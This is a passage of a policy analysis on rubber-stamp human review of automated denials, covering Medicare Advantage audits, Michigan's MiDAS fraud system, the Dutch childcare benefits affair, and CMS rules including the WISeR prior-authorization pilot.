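These figures are bad for naviHealth, but they don't show that the problem is specific to nH Predict. The overturn rate for all 19 companies was 95%. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that decided requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials about as often as everyone else's, the overturn rate for denials by everyone else was roughly 92%. Something seems to be wrong with nursing facility denials across the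 industry, or with how insurers respond to appeals.

UnitedHealth says case managers stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before these denials. If that is accurate, naviHealth's 97% overturn rate for admissions came from denials made without the tool. The figures also exclude decisions to end a stay, for which case managers still use the tool.

HHS OIG concluded from the overturn rate that some patients had initially been refused necessary care, and it raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed. That seems right, because when an insurer reverses nearly every denial it reconsiders, the most likely explanation is that many of the first decisions were poor, even if some reversals had other causes. It is still unknown how many of the unappealed denials were equally poor.

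### The inspector general's 2022 audit

An audit can avoid the selection problem by drawing its sample from all denials. The main audit of this kind is HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The office obtained a list of every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued from June 1 to 7, 2019, nearly 283,000. It randomly selected 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 denials of payment. After it removed duplicates and other cases that didn't belong in the sample, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained.

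Medical coding experts checked each file against the coverage or billing rules the insurer had cited. In 162 cases the question was partly clinical, so a physician also read the medical records. If the physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the office counted it as necessary. If the physician thought it was unnecessary, the denial normally stood without a panel. This procedure probably made the reviewers more likely to miss a wrong denial than to count a correct one as wrong.

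| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Estimated share that met Medicare's coverage rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9–19.3% | 11.7–26.8% |
| Met the rules and reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

A request "met the rules" if original Medicare, the government-run program, would probably have covered it. Claims for payment also had to meet the insurer's own billing rules. By this standard, most of the denials were correct. But if the sampled week was typical, these 15 insurers wrongly refused about 85,000 requests and 1.5 million payments a year.

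Three months later, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong prior authorization denials in the sample. They reversed every denial that somebody appealed, and the rest stood because nobody had appealed them.

Comparing the audit with appeals data suggests that insurers approve a fair number of appeals that a strict outside reviewer would not. By KFF's count, patients appealed 7.5% of prior authorization denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of those appeals, or more than 60 reversals for every 1,000 denials. HHS OIG estimated that in only 28 of every 1,000 denials did the request meet Medicare's rules and the denial get reversed within three months (confidence interval 14 to 57). The comparison is rough because the audit's sample covers one week and 15 insurers.

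### Whether hasty review caused the mistakes

HHS OIG found that wrong prior authorization denials commonly happened because insurers applied clinical criteria that Medicare doesn't use or asked for documents they didn't need. Wrong payment denials came mostly from human error in manual reviews and badly programmed claims systems. The office could not estimate how common each cause was across all denials because the sample contained too few wrong denials.

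Some of these mistakes look rushed. One insurer refused Botox for a patient's incontinence because it lacked information on previous use of the drug, but the records were already in the file. Another refused to pay for radiation for a pancreatic tumor because its reviewer had not seen the prior authorization that the insurer itself had granted. A reviewer who read the whole file would probably have caught both errors.

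A longer review would not have corrected other mistakes. An insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome, who was at risk of falling, because its criteria allowed only one such device every five years and the patient had received a cane within that time. At another insurer, a medical director refused an MRI for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain who had not completed six weeks of treatment. Both denials followed their insurers' criteria, so a doctor could have read every page and still refused, much as Cigna's doctor did on Nick van Terheyden's first appeal.

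The review in cases like these may still have been nominal if the doctor could not depart from the criteria. HHS OIG describes the requirements as mandatory but does not say what would have happened to a reviewer who ignored them. It was also unclear whether CMS would have considered all of these denials improper, because its guidance at the time didn't explain when an insurer's criteria were too strict.

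The audit offers little evidence against software either. The programming errors were mostly about billing, and one involved too little human review. A claims system failed to send certain bills to a person as it should have, and it treated a physical therapist as out of network. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. The office noted that the manual and system errors did not involve reviews of medical necessity.

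The published findings don't include how long reviewers spent on each file or whether software had recommended a denial. According to UnitedHealth, naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare's plans a month after the sampled week. The audit is good evidence that Medicare Advantage insurers wrongly refuse a meaningful share of requests, but it can't show whether nominal review contributed to those mistakes.

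### Later reports and disagreement among reviewers

The inspector general's 2023 report on Medicaid managed care found that private Medicaid plans refused more than 2 million prior authorization requests in 2019, nearly 13% of the total, according to KFF. That is more than twice the 5% that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2018. A denial rate alone does not show how many refusals were wrong, and the Senate staff's figures for post-acute care have the same limitation.

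In its two June 2026 reports on post-acute care, HHS OIG could not determine whether more recent denials of rehabilitation and long-term hospital care were appropriate, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. The office plans to examine a sample of case files next, which would update the 2022 audit for the kind of care at issue in *Lokken*.

Those reviewers may find it hard to agree on which denials are wrong. In another 2026 audit, HHS OIG had an independent medical reviewer check 200 Medicare claims for inpatient rehabilitation. The reviewer concluded that 42 met Medicare's requirements and that the other 158 lacked the documentation to support them. Industry representatives who reviewed the same 158 put the error rate in "the high teens to low twenties". They explained why they considered 19 claims valid, and CMS checked those 19 and accepted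 14.

One reviewer rejected 79% of the claims. The industry thought a much smaller share was faulty, and the agency that wrote the rules sided with the industry on most of the claims it checked. A claim can also lack paperwork even when the care was necessary. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation in June 2024, and many of those refusals might look correct by the first reviewer's standard but wrong by the industry's.

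### Mistakes in the other direction

Insurers also pay claims they should refuse, and appeals almost never reveal these mistakes. When an insurer pays for unnecessary care, neither the patient nor the doctor who billed for it has a reason to complain. An audit that samples only denials will also miss these mistakes.

In October 2026, six large employers sued UnitedHealth over payments of this kind (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren, Whirlpool, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers are self-insured and hired UnitedHealth to handle their workers' claims. They allege that it routinely approved false, fraudulent and inflated claims with their money while collecting fees it didn't disclose.

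These are allegations in a new lawsuit, and they concern improper bills more than medical necessity. But they fit the idea that insurers check claims more carefully when they are paying with their own money. Kraft Heinz's benefits board made that argument against Aetna in June 2023, according to Wille's *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data*. The board alleged that Aetna devoted most of its fraud detection to plans it funded itself and refused to hand over the claims data Kraft needed to judge Aetna's performance.

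If the employers are right, UnitedHealth was too lenient with some claims during the same years that patients accused it of being too strict with others. Both could be true, because UnitedHealth's own money is at stake in Medicare Advantage but not in a self-insured plan. A low denial rate also doesn't prove careful review, because reviewers can rubber-stamp bills by approving them unread, which harms whoever pays.

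### The data that would answer the question

To find out whether hasty reviews cause wrong denials, researchers would need to know, for each denial, how long the reviewer had the file open, which documents the reviewer looked at, and what the software had recommended. They would also need to know whether the patient appealed or the doctor resubmitted the claim, and with what result.

Insurers already have some of this data. Cigna's dashboard, for example, tracked each medical director's output. A simple first step would be to compare how often the fastest and slowest directors' denials are overturned on appeal. That would miss patients who never appealed, so a proper study would have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials without knowing how long the first review took. An agency can re-examine old decisions, as Michigan has done with past fraud findings in its unemployment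 program.

Comparing short reviews with long ones could also mislead, because easy cases take less time. Quick denials might be more accurate than slow ones for that reason alone. A better study would compare doctors who receive similar files, ideally at an insurer that assigns cases at random.

The study could be moderate in size. Suppose 13% of careful reviewers' denials are wrong, compared with 20% of hasty reviewers' denials. With about 440 denials from each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total of about 880 is more than three times the number of prior authorization files in the 2022 audit, but PxDx produced far more denials than that in a single day. A similar sample of approvals would show whether hasty reviewers also approve more improper claims.

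HHS OIG has asked CMS to collect data on individual prior authorization requests, including the type of service and the contractor that handled the request. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG lists the recommendation as unimplemented. According to KFF, CMS is testing more detailed reporting by plan and service this year and expects to require it from all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. Those data should make it easier to spot unusual denial rates, but neither the recommendation nor KFF's description of the pilot mentions review time.

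## Staff review of automated findings in public benefits

Insurers profit from wrong denials that nobody overturns, but profit may not fully explain nominal review. Two government agencies, which have no shareholders, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud with the help of software. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to issue fraud findings. When the agency re-examined nearly 63,000 of them, it reversed 85% of those the computer had made alone and 44% of those that staff had handled. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for officials to check by hand.

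### How MiDAS found fraud

People on unemployment benefits in Michigan report every two weeks on whether they still qualify, and employers report each worker's wages every quarter. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, explains that MiDAS compared these records and flagged possible fraud if someone had both wages and benefits in the same quarter.

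That overlap proves little, because a person can work in January and be unemployed in March. The agency asked employers for weekly figures, but when employers didn't provide them, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally among its 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would assign $500 to each week, so the worker would appear to have hidden eight weeks of earnings despite reporting everything correctly.

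MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. Choosing "I needed the money" led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the person had answered no to the first question. Answering that someone else had filed the claim also led to a finding of intentional fraud.

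People had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online or 14 days by mail, and those who missed the deadline received a finding of intentional fraud by default. Many probably never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it contacted people who had long since stopped collecting benefits. The agency emailed people who had gone paperless to ask them to check their accounts, but didn't mention fraud. It also kept mailing letters to addresses after earlier letters had come back.

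Not every missed deadline was the agency's fault. Someone opened the online account of Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants who sued, 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding.

For a first fraud finding, the penalty was twice the alleged overpayment if the overpayment was less than $500, and four times the overpayment otherwise. The person also had to repay the benefits with 1% monthly interest. The agency billed Cahoo $7,095 for benefits and a $28,380 penalty, then reversed the fraud finding in 2017. If people did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

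### What the staff decided

Michigan law required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts. But the agency's tender for the new system asked for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a later ruling in the same lawsuit from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

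Human involvement varied in practice. Staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire, and for each step the system's log listed either an employee's name or, if MiDAS had done it, the word "batch". The claimants first alleged that people hardly ever reviewed the findings, but later dropped that position and argued that the review was cursory.

The log did not always match the employees' accounts. Hyon Pak answered three questionnaires about his benefits in 2012, before MiDAS existed, and ignored two more that he apparently took for duplicates. On December 29, 2014, an employee entered his old answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases against him. About four hours later, according to the log, "batch" moved the cases from awaiting a decision to closed.

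One employee swore that she had decided Pak's cases herself. Another testified that she saw no evidence of automation, which Judge David Lawson found remarkable. An employee who prepares a case and lets the software finish it might sincerely believe they made the decision. The agency eventually reversed the findings against Pak.

Even when staff made the decision, they used the same "logic trees" as the software. These were if-then rules that led from a questionnaire answer, or a missing one, to a result. Fraud legally requires intent, which the rules could not establish. An examiner who followed them would have reached the computer's answer even with unlimited time and the complete file. This review therefore fails one of the three tests of nominal review, freedom to disagree.

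The loss of discretion seems to have been partly deliberate. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that managed the project, recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture", because staff were reluctant to find fraud and considered it too punitive. CSG also suggested clearer wording for the questionnaire, but the agency did not adopt it. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against using the logic trees for fraud, also without success.

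Director Sharon Moffet-Massey had the automated findings turned off around August 2015, after employees told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a US Labor Department official warned her that a fraud finding "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that the agency's staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. In November the Labor Department formally concluded that Michigan's practice violated federal law.

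### Computer findings and staff findings

In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled an earlier lawsuit by agreeing to review its automated fraud findings, and it chose to include those that staff had worked on. The agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They leave out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

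| Original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

News reports often give a 93% error rate for MiDAS, which comes from an initial review of about 22,000 computer findings. The 85% error rate is a better figure because it covers all the computer findings.

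The error rate was half as high when an investigator was involved. The investigator's involvement probably explains some of the difference, but the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. Reviewers also overturned every finding based only on an unanswered questionnaire, and most of those findings came from the computer. This policy was sensible because a missing reply is not evidence of intent, but it means that the 85% includes people whom nobody had shown to be innocent.

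A reversal also didn't necessarily mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they shouldn't have but hadn't intended to commit fraud. They could still owe the overpayment, but not the penalty of up to four times that amount.

The 44% figure is more useful for judging nominal review, and an interim report helps explain it. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 findings made with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Those cases made up a third of all the findings reviewed, and the other reversals made up about 13%.

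Staff had therefore accepted thousands of findings that rested on weekly wages nobody had confirmed. More time per case would not have helped much unless staff could also reject the averages or get actual weekly figures from the employer. Some people whose findings were reversed may have worked while claiming benefits, because the agency reversed a finding whenever the employer did not supply a weekly breakdown.

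Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from the claimant, and in 7.5% the agency had received relevant information after its decision. Those cases are weaker evidence of a bad first review, although a clearer questionnaire might have brought in some of the information sooner.

The exact share of findings made without human involvement is unclear. The 2017 totals imply 64%, but the federal court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% potentially resulted from "auto-adjudication" as the plaintiffs in the earlier lawsuit used the term. The two figures apparently use different definitions. The findings made without human involvement resemble those of Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government largely removed human checking instead of making it nominal. An article in the AI Incident Database describes Robodebt as a poorly designed algorithm without human oversight.

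### *Bauserman* and the $20 million settlement

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the agency accused him of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He appealed on time through its website, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. He sued on September 9. Three weeks later, the agency declared its findings "null and void" and later returned his money.

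Bauserman still wanted compensation for what had happened in the meantime, and asked to represent others in the same position. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that people can seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. They cannot if the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test that weighs several factors, and would have refused damages in this case. As in the insurance rulings, the court assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights.

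The state agreed to settle three months later. A judge approved the $20 million settlement on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people had joined the case, which works out to an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would receive more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would receive extra. The agency had separately promised $20.8 million in refunds in 2017.

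Cahoo and the other federal plaintiffs did less well. Judge Lawson wrote that there was "strong evidence" that MiDAS's procedures failed basic requirements of due process, but he refused to certify a class because some people had never received a notice, others had received a confusing one, and the amount of human input differed from case to case. In 2023 an appeals court held that Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims against them, without deciding whether the notices were unconstitutional. The court noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had not lost ongoing benefits and could have appealed before the state collected anything (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw).

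The refusal to certify a class could be a warning for the patients suing over PxDx and nH Predict. If some reviewers read the file and others didn't, an insurer can argue that each denial needs its own trial.

### Manual checks in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch risk model was supposed to catch incorrect and possibly fraudulent applications early. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* reports that the tax authority used nationality as one of the risk factors. A non-Dutch parent could therefore get a higher score than a Dutch parent whose application was otherwise identical. Amnesty's 2021 Q&A on the report, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, states that the model was also self-learning.

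Officials checked the applications with high scores, but reportedly did not learn why the model had scored them that way. If so, they lacked the information to judge the flag, however long they spent on the file. Suppose an application scores high mainly because the parent is not Dutch. An official who knows this can dismiss the flag as irrelevant, but one who sees only that the application is high-risk has to assume that something is wrong, and may keep looking until a missing signature or an unclear invoice, which would go unnoticed in a low-scoring application, seems to confirm the suspicion.

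PxDx, by contrast, flags a claim for a simple reason, which is that two codes don't match, but Cigna's doctors allegedly spent about a second on each claim.

A review can be meaningful even if the reviewer isn't told why the software flagged an application. An official could ignore the score and check the application from the beginning, and a reviewer who doesn't know what the software concluded may be less likely to copy it. But that works only if the reviewer also doesn't know that the software flagged the case. An agency could arrange this by mixing flagged applications with randomly chosen ones, which would also let it learn whether the flagged ones contained more errors.

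Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud. Most had low incomes, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. The tax authority suspended benefits and demanded that families repay their allowances in full, often tens of thousands of euros. Families fell into poverty and debt. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, some couples separated and some people died by suicide. The government resigned over the affair. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on applicants' dual nationality.

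Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. A demand for full repayment can ruin a family whether software or an official first suspected them, so better manual checks would have reduced the number of victims, but the penalty would have been just as harsh.

### Staff cuts, penalty income and politics

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money and staff when it adopted MiDAS. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). State auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

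In 2012, the year before MiDAS began issuing findings, the agency cut 432 jobs and kept about 800, according to *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (Wyant, 2012). *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (WNMU-FM, 2012) reported that the state blamed lower federal funding and said caseloads had halved since 2009. The cuts are therefore not good evidence that the state was replacing examiners with software. But they left fewer people to check findings or talk to claimants, and that August the agency answered fewer than 10% of more than a million calls to its customer service lines.

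Penalties also brought in money for a state account that collects interest and penalties from employers. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), an analysis for the Michigan House of Representatives, shows that the account's annual revenue rose from $26.7 million in the last fiscal year before MiDAS to $61 million in 2015–16. It is unknown how much of the increase came from people the agency had wrongly accused.

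This income may have made officials less eager to question the findings, but there is little evidence that the agency depended on it. The apparent profit motive is in one respect stronger than an insurer's. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $200 claim saves at most $200, while Michigan could demand repayment of $500 in benefits plus a $2,000 penalty. But the state spent less than $2 million a year from the account during the two fiscal years in which MiDAS issued most of its findings, and the balance grew to $110 million. The state used the money for large job-training programs only later. The agency also said it had never collected the penalty in many of the reversed cases.

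The Dutch affair had more to do with politics. OpenGlobalRights traces it to the country's political climate and an assumption that non-citizens were more likely to commit fraud. Officials under that pressure could wrongly accuse families even if the recovered money made no difference to their agency's budget.

Review can evidently be nominal even when no company profits from denials. Michigan is an imperfect test because the state gained from penalties, but the known pressure on its examiners came from rigid rules and a push to find more fraud. At Cigna, former medical directors describe productivity targets. Removing those targets, or an insurer's financial stake in denials, would not help a reviewer who still has to apply a bad rule.

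Agencies have good reasons to look for fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the state's unemployment agency paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic. A December 2023 audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or living in nursing homes. Software is well suited to finding such cases by comparing records, because it is much easier to determine whether a claimant has died than whether a claimant meant to deceive.

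## Medicare's rules on algorithms and its own prior authorization pilot

CMS regulates the private insurers in Medicare Advantage, and since January 2026 it has also been testing automated review in the part of Medicare the government runs itself. Its rules for the insurers limit the grounds for refusing care and require a clinician to review every medical-necessity denial, but they don't set a minimum time for the clinician to spend on each case. The pilot, called WISeR, doesn't set one either, and it pays the reviewing companies a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care.

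### The 2023 coverage rule

CMS had already told Medicare Advantage plans in guidance not to use stricter criteria than Medicare's own, but the inspector general's 2022 audit found that some insurers were refusing care on grounds Medicare doesn't use. CMS made the guidance binding in *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (CMS-4201-F), a rule released in April 2023 that applies to coverage from January 1, 2024.

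Plans must now follow Medicare's national and local coverage policies and the general conditions in Medicare law for nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation and home health care. A plan can refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient doesn't meet Medicare's criteria for that setting. If a patient qualifies for a nursing facility, for example, the plan can't refuse it because home care would be cheaper. A plan also can't make patients try another treatment first when Medicare's criteria are complete and don't require it, though some drugs are an exception.

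Where Medicare's criteria are incomplete, a plan may write its own, but it has to publish them with a summary of the evidence and its reasoning. CMS said the evidence should come from widely used treatment guidelines or strong published research, and that unpublished findings or an insurer's internal analysis would not be enough. That seems to rule out using nH Predict's estimates as a coverage criterion, since in 2023 naviHealth could not point to a peer-reviewed study of their accuracy.

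The rule also requires a plan to consider the patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, and to involve its medical director "where appropriate", according to the law firm King & Spalding's *New Medicare Advantage Regulations Add Provider and Beneficiary Protections*. Under the older wording, which FindLaw reproduces, the clinician who reviews a medical-necessity denial had to have "sufficient medical and other expertise". The 2023 rule requires expertise in a field appropriate to the service, much like the standard that already applied to doctors who decide appeals. Neither version describes what the reviewer has to do or how long the review should take.

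### What a plan may do with a prediction

On February 6, 2024, less than three months after the *Lokken* lawsuit began, CMS sent insurers a memo answering questions about the rule. Members of the House of Representatives had urged the agency in November 2023 to look at how insurers used algorithms, according to Reed Smith's *CMS confirms Medicare Advantage organizations may use AI* (2024).

The memo lets plans use algorithms and AI to help make coverage decisions, but the plan is responsible for making sure the tool "complies with all applicable rules", as quoted in JD Supra's *CMS Issues Guidance on Usage of AI*. In CMS's example of post-acute care, a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

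Coverage depends on whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria, and the predicted length of stay isn't one of them. Suppose the software predicts 17 days. If the patient still needs daily skilled care on day 17, coverage should continue, subject to Medicare's overall limit on covered days. If the patient no longer needs it on day 12, the plan can end coverage then. In both cases, someone has to reassess the patient before the plan sends the notice.

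This would probably have made Frances Walter's denial harder to defend, because it relied partly on the prediction. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care and scheduling reviews, which is compatible with the memo. But the word "alone" permits a lot, since a doctor who gives the prediction heavy weight and adds one line from the therapy notes has not relied on the prediction alone.

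In late 2024 CMS proposed further rules for 2026 that would have required plans to ensure their use of AI gave members equitable access to care. The final rule, CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes* (2025), did not adopt them. The proposed rules were mainly about discrimination, so they would probably have done little to stop doctors from signing denials without reading the file.

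### Would the rules forbid a denial signed in seconds?

The PxDx lawsuits concern employer plans, which the Medicare rules don't cover. A Medicare Advantage plan that denied care as medically unnecessary without anyone looking at the patient's records would violate the requirement to consider the medical history and clinical notes.

A review that is individual in name only is a harder case. Suppose a nurse reads the records and recommends a denial, and a doctor looks at the file for ten seconds and signs. The plan could argue that it considered the notes, because the nurse read them, and that a physician reviewed the decision. CMS could reply that a ten-second look is not a review, much as Judge Drozd reasoned that Cigna's doctors could hardly oversee an algorithm in 1.2 seconds. But the regulation doesn't define "reviewed", so the plan would have a reasonable defense.

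| Practice in a Medicare Advantage plan | Under the 2023 rule and 2024 memo |
|---|---|
| Ending a stay only because the predicted date has arrived | Forbidden |
| Refusing a nursing facility to a patient who meets Medicare's criteria for one | Forbidden |
| Denying care as medically unnecessary when nobody has consulted the patient's records | Forbidden |
| Using the predicted date to schedule a review | Allowed |
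| Having a doctor sign within seconds after a nurse has read the records | Not expressly forbidden |
| Judging case managers by how closely stays match the predictions | Not addressed |

The rules therefore address what reviewers must consider more than how much time they have or how free they are to disagree. They would still help a conscientious reviewer, because a doctor whose employer wants a stricter standard than Medicare's can now cite a regulation that forbids it.

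### What plans have to document

Each insurer must have a committee, led by a medical director, that approves its policies for reviewing care and checks them at least once a year. Most members must be practicing physicians, and at least one physician must be independent of the insurer. The committee must record the reasons for its decisions about those policies, show CMS the records on request, and document how it handles conflicts of interest.

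These records cover policies, and the committee doesn't have to record how long a doctor spent on a denial. An insurer could have well-documented criteria and still give its doctors too little time to apply them.

CMS asked whether the committee should also check that the plan's decisions followed its approved policies throughout the year, and many commenters were in favor. One suggested random audits and a check of the "duration of time between denials issued". CMS replied that ongoing oversight by the committee was unnecessary because plans already had to follow the coverage rules, but said it would consider the comments in the future.

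The time between denials would have been a useful warning sign. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds, which would be obvious in a list of decision times. Short gaps wouldn't prove that a doctor skipped the files, because the doctor could spend the morning reading them and then sign all the denials together. But they would show an auditor where to look, and insurers' systems probably already record the time of each decision.

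CMS also asked for comments on how plans end post-acute care and on what leads to errors in manual reviews. It had proposed no regulations on either subject and adopted none.

### Enforcement

CMS told commenters that it would enforce the rule through audits, complaints and the staff who manage its contracts with insurers. WHCA, a state nursing home association, reports in *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule* that the 2024 memo also addressed enforcement. It is unclear whether CMS has since penalized an insurer for relying on a prediction or for a doctor's hasty review.

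An auditor could find this kind of violation more easily if the file showed which records the doctor had opened. Without that, the auditor has only a signature and a set of records from which to judge whether the denial was right. That can catch wrong denials, but not nominal reviews that happened to reach the right decision.

The rule does not seem to have solved the problem quickly. Insurers reversed 95% of the appealed nursing facility denials from June 2024, five months after the rule took effect. There is no comparable figure from before the rule, so it may still have prevented some bad denials.

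### WISeR brings private reviewers into traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private technology companies now review requests for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot is due to run until December 31, 2031. CMS set out the design in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025).

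The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS originally listed 15 groups of services but delayed two of them in April 2026, according to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims*. The agency wanted services that were costly or common, had published coverage criteria and could be safely delayed. It also wanted some that software could approve with little manual work.

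CMS makes a reasonable case for checking such care. It cites estimates that waste makes up about a quarter of US health spending, and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary surgery can also injure people. After Medicare began requiring prior authorization for a few outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, its spending on them fell by about a third between the second half of 2019, when it was $51 million, and the same period in 2023, when it was $35 million. The drop doesn't show how much of the care patients no longer received was unnecessary. Better evidence comes from an evaluation of prior authorization for regular ambulance rides, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

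A doctor in one of the six states can ask for approval in advance, from the company or through the contractor that normally processes Medicare claims. The company then "affirms" the request, meaning Medicare will probably pay, or issues a "non-affirmation". Software can affirm a request without human review, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every non-affirmation.

The process is formally optional. A doctor who skips it can treat the patient and bill Medicare, but the company will then check the claim before Medicare pays, which can take weeks or months. A doctor can also proceed after a non-affirmation, and if Medicare then refuses the claim, the patient and doctor have the usual appeal rights. Few doctors are likely to do so with expensive surgery, because they or the patient could have to pay for it.

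Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. This is an easier way to correct a bad first decision than an ordinary appeal, but the doctor still has to do the work and the patient has to wait.

The clinician requirement is similar to the one for Medicare Advantage and has the same weakness. The companies must report how long they take to reach a decision, but this measures how long the doctor waits for an answer. If a request sits in a queue for two days and a clinician then reviews it for ten seconds, it counts as a two-day decision.

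### How the companies earn money

Medicare reimburses its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews. Under WISeR, a company receives a percentage of the spending that its non-affirmations prevent, so it gains financially from refusals, much as EviCore does under its risk contracts. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts the share at up to 20%.

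To calculate the company's payment, CMS counts the requests the company refused that never led to a paid claim, and multiplies that number by the average amount Medicare paid for such claims in the region over the previous 12 months. It then subtracts a percentage for claims that the regular contractors would have refused anyway, and pays the company its share of the rest.

Suppose a company refuses 100 requests for a procedure that costs Medicare $5,000 on average. Doctors successfully resubmit ten of them and win appeals on another five. The regular contractors used to refuse 3% of these claims, and the company gets a 20% share.

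| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refusals that stand | 85 |
| Spending prevented, at $5,000 each | $425,000 |
| After subtracting 3% | $412,250 |
| Company's 20% share | $82,450 |
| Share after a 10% cut for poor quality | $74,205 |

The company earns $970 for each refusal that stands, which easily covers the roughly $50 cost of a careful 20-minute review. But it earns nothing when a review ends in approval, and it keeps the $970 from a wrong refusal if the doctor gives up.

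CMS included several safeguards against this problem. It pays the companies only once for repeated refusals of the same service for the same patient within 120 days. If a doctor resubmits a request, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year, and if an appeal succeeds, it takes the money back. It also audits whether the companies' decisions follow Medicare's criteria, adjusts their pay based on quality, and can withhold payment or end a contract.

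The audits are potentially the best of these safeguards, because they can catch wrong refusals that nobody challenges. The quality adjustment looks weaker, because low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. That figure comes from CMS's reporting guide for the companies, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), EFF's account of about 1,000 pages of records it obtained by suing the agency. In the example above, ten more refusals that last would make up for a 10% cut. A company that tried this would risk losing its contract, so the incentive depends partly on how willing CMS is to end contracts.

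### Delays and refusals in the first months

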